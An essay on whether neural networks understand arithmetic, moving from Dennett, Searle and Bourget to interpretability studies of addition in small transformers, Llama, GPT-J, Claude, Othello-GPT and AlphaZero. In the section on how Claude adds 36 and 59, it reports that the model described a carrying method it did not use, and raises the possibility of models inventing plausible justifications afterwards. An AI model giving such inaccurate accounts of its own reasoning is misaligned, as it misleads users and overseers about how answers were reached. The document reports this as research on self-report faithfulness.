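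Dennett also used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason behind what a system does that the system itself need not have. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will get more food, but the chick doesn't need to know that.

The network's use of several frequencies has a rationale of this kind, since it sets the right answer clearly apart from the others. But the network can't use that rationale to work out whether a larger modulus would need another frequency. Dennett could therefore say that the network is competent at adding, and that it adds in a sensible way for good reasons, but that it doesn't comprehend those reasons.

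A critic might object that, on this view, a pocket calculator also has a little comprehension. That would hardly have troubled Dennett, who was willing to attribute minimal beliefs to a thermostat. A harder question is whether adding more competences ever produces comprehension, or only a more competent system. Dennett responds by asking what would be missing from a system with all the competences of someone who understands, and his opponents think they can identify it.

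Measurements matter more to Dennett's view than to any other considered here. If researchers found that a network could use its circles for subtraction without outside help, or could detect the removal of frequency 52 and adjust to it, Dennett would have reason to credit it with a little more comprehension. Since he thinks comprehension comes in degrees, no single finding would have to settle the matter.

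### A Chinese room for modular addition

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in a locked room with a great deal of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese shapes to pass out in response to the shapes that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming shapes as stories and questions, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. His argument has three steps:

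1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes.
2. A person can follow any such rules without understanding the symbols.
3. So running a program, whichever program it is, isn't enough for understanding.

Searle would treat an adding machine the same way. He says his own understands nothing because it is "not in that line of business". A computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print "4", but in his view it has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything.

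This argument applies equally if the network learned its method, because anyone with a pencil could do the network's arithmetic. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the weights into and out of the 512 units and the final output weights require about 145,000 multiplications for each sum. At ten seconds each, these would take a person about ten weeks of full-time work.

An ideal clock network would be much quicker to work through by hand. Suppose Ruth, who knows trigonometry, sits in a room with a ledger that lists 113 unfamiliar shapes and ten decimals for each, arranged in five pairs. Nobody has told her that the shapes stand for numbers. She receives two cards, each showing a shape. Following a set of rules, she multiplies and combines the decimals for those two shapes, scores all 113 shapes against the result, and passes out the shape with the highest score. This takes her 1,150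 multiplications.

One day the cards show the shapes that people outside call 55 and 71. The first pair of decimals is 0.392 and −0.920 for one card, and 0.288 and −0.958 for the other. Ruth combines them into −0.768 and −0.640, does the same for the other four pairs, and eventually passes the shape for 13 outside.

After a while she notices that the squares of the two decimals in a pair always add up to 1, so each pair gives a point on a circle. She recognises the rules as the angle-addition identities. When she sorts the shapes by angle, she finds 113 evenly spaced points. She can then get every answer without the ledger by counting places round a ring. Ruth now understands the algorithm well enough to replace it with a simpler one. She still can't tell whether the shapes stand for numbers, the hours on an unusual clock, or anything else that repeats after 113 steps.

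In the original room, the man could sort Chinese characters for years and never find out that one of them refers to hamburgers. Ruth can discover nearly everything about her symbols, because the table of sums determines only a cycle of 113 places. Training couldn't have selected the network's states to represent anything she can't discover. Searle's objection that the symbols mean nothing to the machine is therefore weaker for modular addition than for language.

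But Ruth's case supports him on a different point, that a person can carry out the algorithm without understanding it. Her understanding came from knowing trigonometry and looking for patterns, and following the rules in the ledger requires neither. If Tom, who has never heard of a cosine, took over, he would produce the same answers without understanding the algorithm or the sums.

### Does the whole room understand?

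The first reply Searle discusses is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. By the same reasoning, we could not infer from Tom's ignorance whether the room as a whole understands addition.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. Tom could likewise memorise all 1,130 decimals in the ledger and leave the room, so that everything in the system would be inside him. Searle's argument implies that the system can't understand, since Tom doesn't.

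A person who memorizes the rules of Searle's Chinese room may not understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that the process he runs in his head doesn't understand it either. A computer can simulate a second computer, and the simulated one can crash while the real one keeps working, even though the whole simulation is inside the real machine. John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) makes a similar point by calling the person Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agrees that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese but thinks Dr. Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding are met.

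The same caution applies to Ruth. If she memorised the ledger, the same process would run in her head as in Tom's, so her understanding the algorithm wouldn't automatically mean that the process understood it. We can't infer whether the process understands the algorithm from whether the person does.

McCarthy's proviso matters for the network because the systems reply, if it succeeds, shows only that such a process could understand. We still have to ask whether this one meets the conditions. The process in Tom's head is the clock algorithm, so it has the same claim to understanding as an ideal clock network. That claim is much stronger for understanding the sums than for understanding the method.

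Searle also objects that the systems reply implies that too many things understand, since his stomach processes information under some description. The tests that rule out contrived translations would also rule out describing the stomach as an adding machine, but not describing a calculator as one, so the objection still has some force.

Searle also argued that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. But some simulations do produce the real thing: a simulated adding machine produces real sums. The argument therefore works only if understanding is more like rain than like adding. The Chinese room could show this only if the man's ignorance counted as the whole system's ignorance.

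On Searle's view, no measurement of the network's computation could show that it understands. He says we would naturally attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, but would stop once we learned that formal rules explained its behaviour. By that reasoning, when Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds, they weakened the case that it understands.

Searle thinks that some machines can understand, since he regards the brain as a machine. He thinks it is an empirical question whether anything other than a brain has the necessary causal powers, but he gives no test for them. If a computer chip did have them, any understanding would be due to the chip and not to the network's weights, since the same weights printed in a ledger would lack those powers.

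### Grasping as conscious experience

*The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget 2015) begins with people who know a fact but don't fully appreciate it. A pupil learns that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but the figure means little to her until she sees an apple seed next to a basketball. A student follows each step of a proof and trusts the teacher who says it is valid, but only later sees how the conclusion follows.

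Bourget considers two explanations of what changes in such cases. One is that the person becomes better at drawing conclusions. But the pupil could already calculate with the figure, and it is hard to say how many conclusions she would have to be able to draw. Every statement has infinitely many consequences and a brain can derive only finitely many, so the share that anyone can derive is always zero. The other is that the content enters conscious experience. Bourget thinks this fits the cases better, and concludes that grasping something is consciously experiencing it.

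Bourget's later version of the theory, in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, allows for degrees of grasping. A person grasps a thought to the extent that it is made up of experiences of the parts of its content, or of dispositions to have such experiences. Someone who is asleep can therefore still grasp a proof. On this view, a network with no experiences and no disposition to have any would grasp nothing, even if it passed all of Hills's tests of ability.

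The theory also implies that people grasp less about numbers than we might expect. Bourget points out that 7 × 100 = 700 is easy to see, but the same fact in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, is hard to see even for someone who knows both notations. If we grasped the numbers themselves, he argues, the notation wouldn't matter. He thinks that with large numbers we mostly grasp symbols and rules, which let us imitate thinkers who really grasp such facts. He also cites evidence that people have no innate capacity to represent exact numbers above four.

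By this standard, someone who adds 55 and 71 on paper and then subtracts 113 hardly grasps the sum either. She would grasp it better by picturing a dial whose pointer goes once round and a little further, although she couldn't picture exactly 113 marks. Bourget's theory therefore makes her more like the network than one might expect. The theory also suggests that trigonometry helps people understand the network partly because it turns a table of 12,769 entries into something they can visualise.

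The main objection to requiring consciousness is that much thinking seems to happen without it. The philosopher Ned Block holds that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously. Skilled typists often can't say which letters are next to each other on the keyboard, though they hit the right keys. Poincaré reported that the solution to a mathematical problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he wasn't consciously thinking about it. It seems natural to say that some part of him had understood the problem before he became aware of the answer.

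Bourget could reply that Poincaré's earlier unconscious processing was useful, but that he grasped the solution only when it became conscious. He also argues that many conscious experiences of thinking go unnoticed, because noticing them takes extra effort. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone who reports no relevant experience might still have had one.

Other critics ask about a creature that experiences a complicated proposition but can't reason with it at all. Bourget is willing to say the creature grasps it. He gives little weight to intuitions about such strange cases, because he uses "grasping" for whatever the ordinary human cases turn out to have in common. He compares people who attribute understanding to AI systems with people who call whales fish because they don't know the biology.

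The comparison is fair but limited, since a whale can swim without being a fish. The network might similarly lack what Bourget calls grasping and still have some other state that deserves to be called understanding, such as the tacit kind that Freeborn describes. Bourget's theory describes what happens when a person finally sees the point of something, but it doesn't show that no other state could play a similar role.

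Evidence of consciousness would affect Bourget's verdict, but more evidence about the rotation mechanism would not. Bourget notes that most materialist theories identify consciousness with a kind of short-term memory, and on many of them this memory makes information available throughout the brain. If such a theory is right, the network's wiring counts against consciousness, because activity passes only once from the inputs to the scores and there are no separate systems to share it. If panpsychists are right that experience underlies all physical processes, examining the weights probably couldn't settle the question. Even then, the network would have to experience the ring of 113 places, or something close to it, and not just have some experience or other.

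## Applying the same steps to larger systems

Unlike the small network, large language models are trained on human explanations of arithmetic and trigonometry, so they can define a cosine or describe how to carry the one. Quine held that a rule can guide people only if they can state it, a condition the small network could not meet because it could not state rules. A language model can, but the rule it states may not be the one that produces its answers. Addition is a good test case because researchers have studied the internal computations several models use to add.

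### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although there is no obvious reason for a language model to use circles for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

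Inside the models, each number has a position on four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle that repeats after 10, for example, gives the last digit. Each circle turns ordinary addition into a small case of modular addition:

| Circle repeats after | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
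| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, so the circles alone can't distinguish them. The models therefore also need some measure of overall size, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a component that grows roughly linearly with the number. Circles combined with a line make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they changed the first number in a sum and then put back a reconstruction of the original number's state, built from only nine quantities (two for each circle and one for the line). At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for putting back the complete state. A reconstruction also built from nine quantities, but using powers of the number, raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility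 alone doesn't explain the result.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the position of the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm. They suppose that the model combines the angles using the angle-addition identities, but they couldn't isolate that step. Their title therefore claims more than their experiments establish, since the pizza algorithm also starts with the angles of two numbers and ends with the angle of their sum. They accept that the clock could be one method among several, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

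### The module that also adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. Llama places the months around a circle, so it could instead have moved six places round that circle, a method like the small network's but with a modulus of 12.

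The researchers asked Llama about every month and every interval from one to 24 months. It was right every time the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when the count went past December. This was the first sign that Llama might not be counting around a circle of months, where passing December should be no harder than passing any other month.

They then located the addition in layer 18 of the model's 32 layers. At the position where Llama produces its answer, they couldn't reliably find the circle of months until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared. Copying activity between tasks gave much stronger evidence:

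- When they ran 6 + 8 and copied the part of the activity that carries the sum into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Across such tests, it gave the expected month about as often as it answers month questions correctly by itself.
- When they copied in the other direction, from six months after August into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of these tests gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and none made a month more likely.

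The stray 114 makes sense if the network represents the sum on circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on any circle whose period divides 100.

Copying also showed what went wrong in some incorrect answers. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. Llama gets this question wrong, but its activity in layer 18 contains 30. The correct sum came out in 63% of the tests on questions Llama had answered incorrectly. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

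Just 28 processing units, about 0.2% of those in the layer, perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other units left it at 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, one for each circle, and the same units handle sums, months, weekdays and hours.

In another test, the researchers found the circles using only ordinary sums, then moved the activity along them during questions about months, days and hours. The answers changed as predicted, which meets Geiger and colleagues' requirement that a good explanation also apply to new cases. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from the company behind the study, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete.

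Weekdays fit less neatly. Copying from weekdays into sums gave results four too high, as if Monday were 5. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days, and they didn't study how it converts 14 into February.

Llama does badly when the same kind of problem is written in mathematical language, as in "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" Its accuracy on these questions was lower than on questions about months with sums in the same range. The adding mechanism works for months without the word "mod", and using the word doesn't reliably get Llama to the right answer. Having a framework available in words evidently isn't enough for Llama to use it in the computation.

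### One algorithm or many heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival account of addition in largely the same models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. It concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each favour certain answers, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

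One unit in the smaller Llama model, for instance, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range, including 158. Other units respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because several of them raise it. About 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the model to do the arithmetic correctly. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important units to at least one type of heuristic.

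On both accounts, the main computation happens in the middle and later layers, and few units matter. A unit that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 would count as a heuristic on one account and as part of a circle on the other, so the 91% isn't evidence for one over the other. That figure also depends on a fairly lenient standard, because the researchers assigned a unit to a type if its strongest responses overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%.

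Kantamneni and Tegmark say the units work together to build a representation of the sum, which later layers then read. Nikankin and colleagues instead describe an unordered collection of rules that support answers independently. If the rules were independent, we would have no particular reason to expect the sum of 6 and 8 to work when substituted into a question about August.

The experiments on months therefore favour a shared representation, at least in layer 18 of one model. Feucht and colleagues also found that the units for each circle jointly produce an arrow pointing at the correct angle, although no single unit gives the answer. Each of Llama's units multiplies two totals. For months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 units take one number through the first total and the other number through the second, which could supply the multiplication that the clock algorithm needs. But in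 ordinary addition, all 28 units mix the two numbers in both totals, so the exact method is still unknown.

Range rules such as the one for 150 to 180 may still contribute, since circles alone don't determine the overall size. The evidence fits a coordinated set of circles alongside rougher size estimates better than it fits a pure clock or a collection of unrelated tricks.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

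In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar combination when they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at about 92. Another finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. These two would be enough, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* lists a further path that gives the last two digits, 95.

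Schools teach a different method. A pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 tens. None of the paths in Claude carries a 1. The estimate of the size replaces that step by favouring 95 over 85.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. This description did not match the paths they had traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, while training shaped its method of adding based on the answers that method produced.

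The evidence for the internal paths also has limits. The researchers traced them in a simplified stand-in for the model, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they also checked their account by intervening on the model itself, and the paths they describe differ greatly from the school method.

### What an explanation tests

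Claude's reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone who follows its steps will get the right result, but it doesn't accurately describe how Claude got the answer. Two of Hills's six abilities involve giving explanations, and both concern why an answer is correct. A language model can therefore pass on these two, where the small network failed, without knowing anything about its own method.

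A single explanation is weak evidence even that the model understands the sum, because the model could be repeating a familiar text. A more informative test would change the problem so that the usual words no longer fit. In base 8, where each place is worth eight times the one to its right, 36 + 57 is 115. The 6 and 7 make thirteen, which is one eight and 5, so the 1 is carried. The carried 1, the 3 and the 5 make nine, which is one eight and 1. A system that can adapt the method and explain it in this way is doing more than repeating a stock description of carrying.

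People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. This doesn't show that they understood nothing about stockings. Similarly, Claude's false self-report doesn't show that it fails to understand addition, but it does show that Claude's self-reports are poor evidence about its algorithm.

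If the model writes out its working before it answers, what it writes becomes part of its input, so a written "carry the 1" can affect the next step. The stated rule can then guide the calculation in something close to Quine's sense, even if each small step still uses circles and estimates. However, Anthropic raises the possibility that Claude sometimes makes up a plausible argument for a conclusion it has already reached. Changing the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes would help show whether the answer depends on them.

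### Training models to report their own computations

Researchers have started to train models to give better reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly chosen weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately, although nobody had told them the values. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for other kinds of decision.

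These reports describe what a model tends to choose, which an outsider could also work out by watching enough choices. They don't describe the steps that lead to a choice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing those steps. The researchers trained models to describe, among other things, what particular features inside a model encode and what would happen if someone altered the model's activity, using measurements of its internals as the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

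That comparison suggests that the models draw on some access to their own workings, and not only on general knowledge about language models. But a report trained in this way can't be more trustworthy than the measurements behind it. If several explanations pass the same tests, the training will teach the model to repeat whichever one the researchers chose.

Language models seem to have unreliable access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and injection strength.

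The same approach could test a model's reports about how it adds. Researchers could train a model to describe its method, then disable its estimate of the answer's size without telling it. The report would depend on the computation if it changed to match, but would be another learned text if it still described the old method.

### A motley mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz, who credit the small network with principled understanding, think large models are harder to judge because each one contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A large model has room for many ways of doing the same task, and training does little to narrow them to one. Several run at once, and their combined effect determines the answer. Some apply a general principle, while others rely on shallow shortcuts or memorised text.

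Models are more likely to accept the argument "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid argument with absurd premises about apples and institutions. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it.

Beckmann and Queloz also cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who looked for weights that matter across many inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but left their logical reasoning largely intact. This suggests that researchers can at least partly separate the parts of the mixture.

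People also mix shortcuts with principles, so such a mixture alone doesn't rule out understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people differ from models in their ability to notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle. They conclude that a model's success alone doesn't justify the trust we would give a person with the same record, because that success could come from a principle or from many shortcuts.

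Llama's addition module, however, uses the same 28 units for months, days and hours. A model with no pressure to economise could have developed a separate method for each, and Goodfire suggests that the limited number of parameters encourages reuse. A large model can evidently contain some unified mechanisms. Llama's general mechanism for addition was reliable, but the model still gave wrong answers because it was weak at converting the sum back to a month.

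### Crystallized and fluid understanding

Beckmann and Queloz took their distinction between crystallized and fluid understanding from psychologists' work on intelligence. Llama's addition module is crystallized, like the small network's method. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on a problem.

Beckmann and Queloz's main test for fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Their claim that these puzzles are typically harder for language models than for people is out of date as a general statement. In February 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a verified score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a score of 97.5% for Claude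 Opus 5 on the original version.

A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard set-up.

These results are good evidence that some systems can find and use rules they haven't met before, but they don't show how. A model may work out much of its answer in long written reasoning, where the rules it states can guide it, and part of the skill may have become crystallized through practice on similar puzzles. High scores also don't imply that a model can describe how it adds, which is a separate ability.

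### Othello without a board

Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, shows how much the observer's choice of concepts can matter. Its training data included neither the rules nor the board positions. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore alter many squares.

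The model nearly always produces legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz recount that this held even when its training data excluded the quarter of all possible games that begin with a certain opening move. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to read the state of each square from the model's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Linear readings worked badly, so the second network may have been working out much of the board state itself.

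Nanda and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to the labels. Earlier researchers had looked for black and white discs, but simple readings were almost perfect when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels to the other, but this takes an extra step because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. When researchers changed the model's internal record of a square, it produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

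The model's internal structure existed before anyone found the right terms to describe it, and describing it in the wrong terms made it look more complicated than it was.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned without human games or language. In chess, it started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing about 44 million games against itself. Its neural network evaluates a position and suggests moves, and a search explores where they lead.

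McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, from the network's activity. But this method can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for others in three steps:

1. They compared the continuations that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones, and looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept.
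2. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each candidate. They kept a candidate only if this helped the weaker version on new positions of the same kind.
3. They removed candidates that patterns from human games could account for as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters. Each grandmaster chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

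The study had four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so part of the gain may have come from players getting used to its style. The success with the weaker program does show that the examples contained something learnable before any human saw them.

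The study bears directly on whether understanding requires interpretive frameworks. Nanda and colleagues already knew trigonometry when they analysed the small network, but the researchers in this study had no names for the concepts they were looking for. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a verbal definition. So a system can contain a useful concept that its observers lack, and people can begin to acquire that concept before they have words for it.

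There is a much stronger case that AlphaZero understands chess than that it understands how it plays, including which concepts it uses. The researchers found the directions, chose the examples and designed the lessons. AlphaZero used those directions to choose moves, but there is no evidence that any part of it keeps track of them.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Behavioural tests can show what a system can do, and well-chosen ones can rule out some methods. For example, Llama had trouble with calculations that went past December, which was evidence against it using rotation round a circle of months even before anyone examined its internals. But a system could get a perfect score using the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a large set of heuristics. Tests would tell us most about understanding if they required the system to explain, adapt and correct a method in cases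 its training is unlikely to have covered.

Internal evidence can show which of those methods a system uses. It can also reveal abilities that are missing from the system's answers, as when it computes the correct sum but names the wrong month. Such evidence is most useful when a description found in one task predicts the effect of an intervention in another. It can't settle whether understanding requires consciousness, or how unified a mixture of mechanisms must be to count as understanding. A failure to find a mechanism may only mean that researchers used the wrong labels, as with Othello-GPT's discs.

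A self-report can show that a system can state and apply a human explanation, which the small network and AlphaZero can't do. The report is evidence about the system's own algorithm only if it matches the mechanism researchers find inside the system and changes when they change that mechanism. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails the first test. A model that passed both would have a state that tracks a fact about its own method, which is what the small network most clearly lacks.
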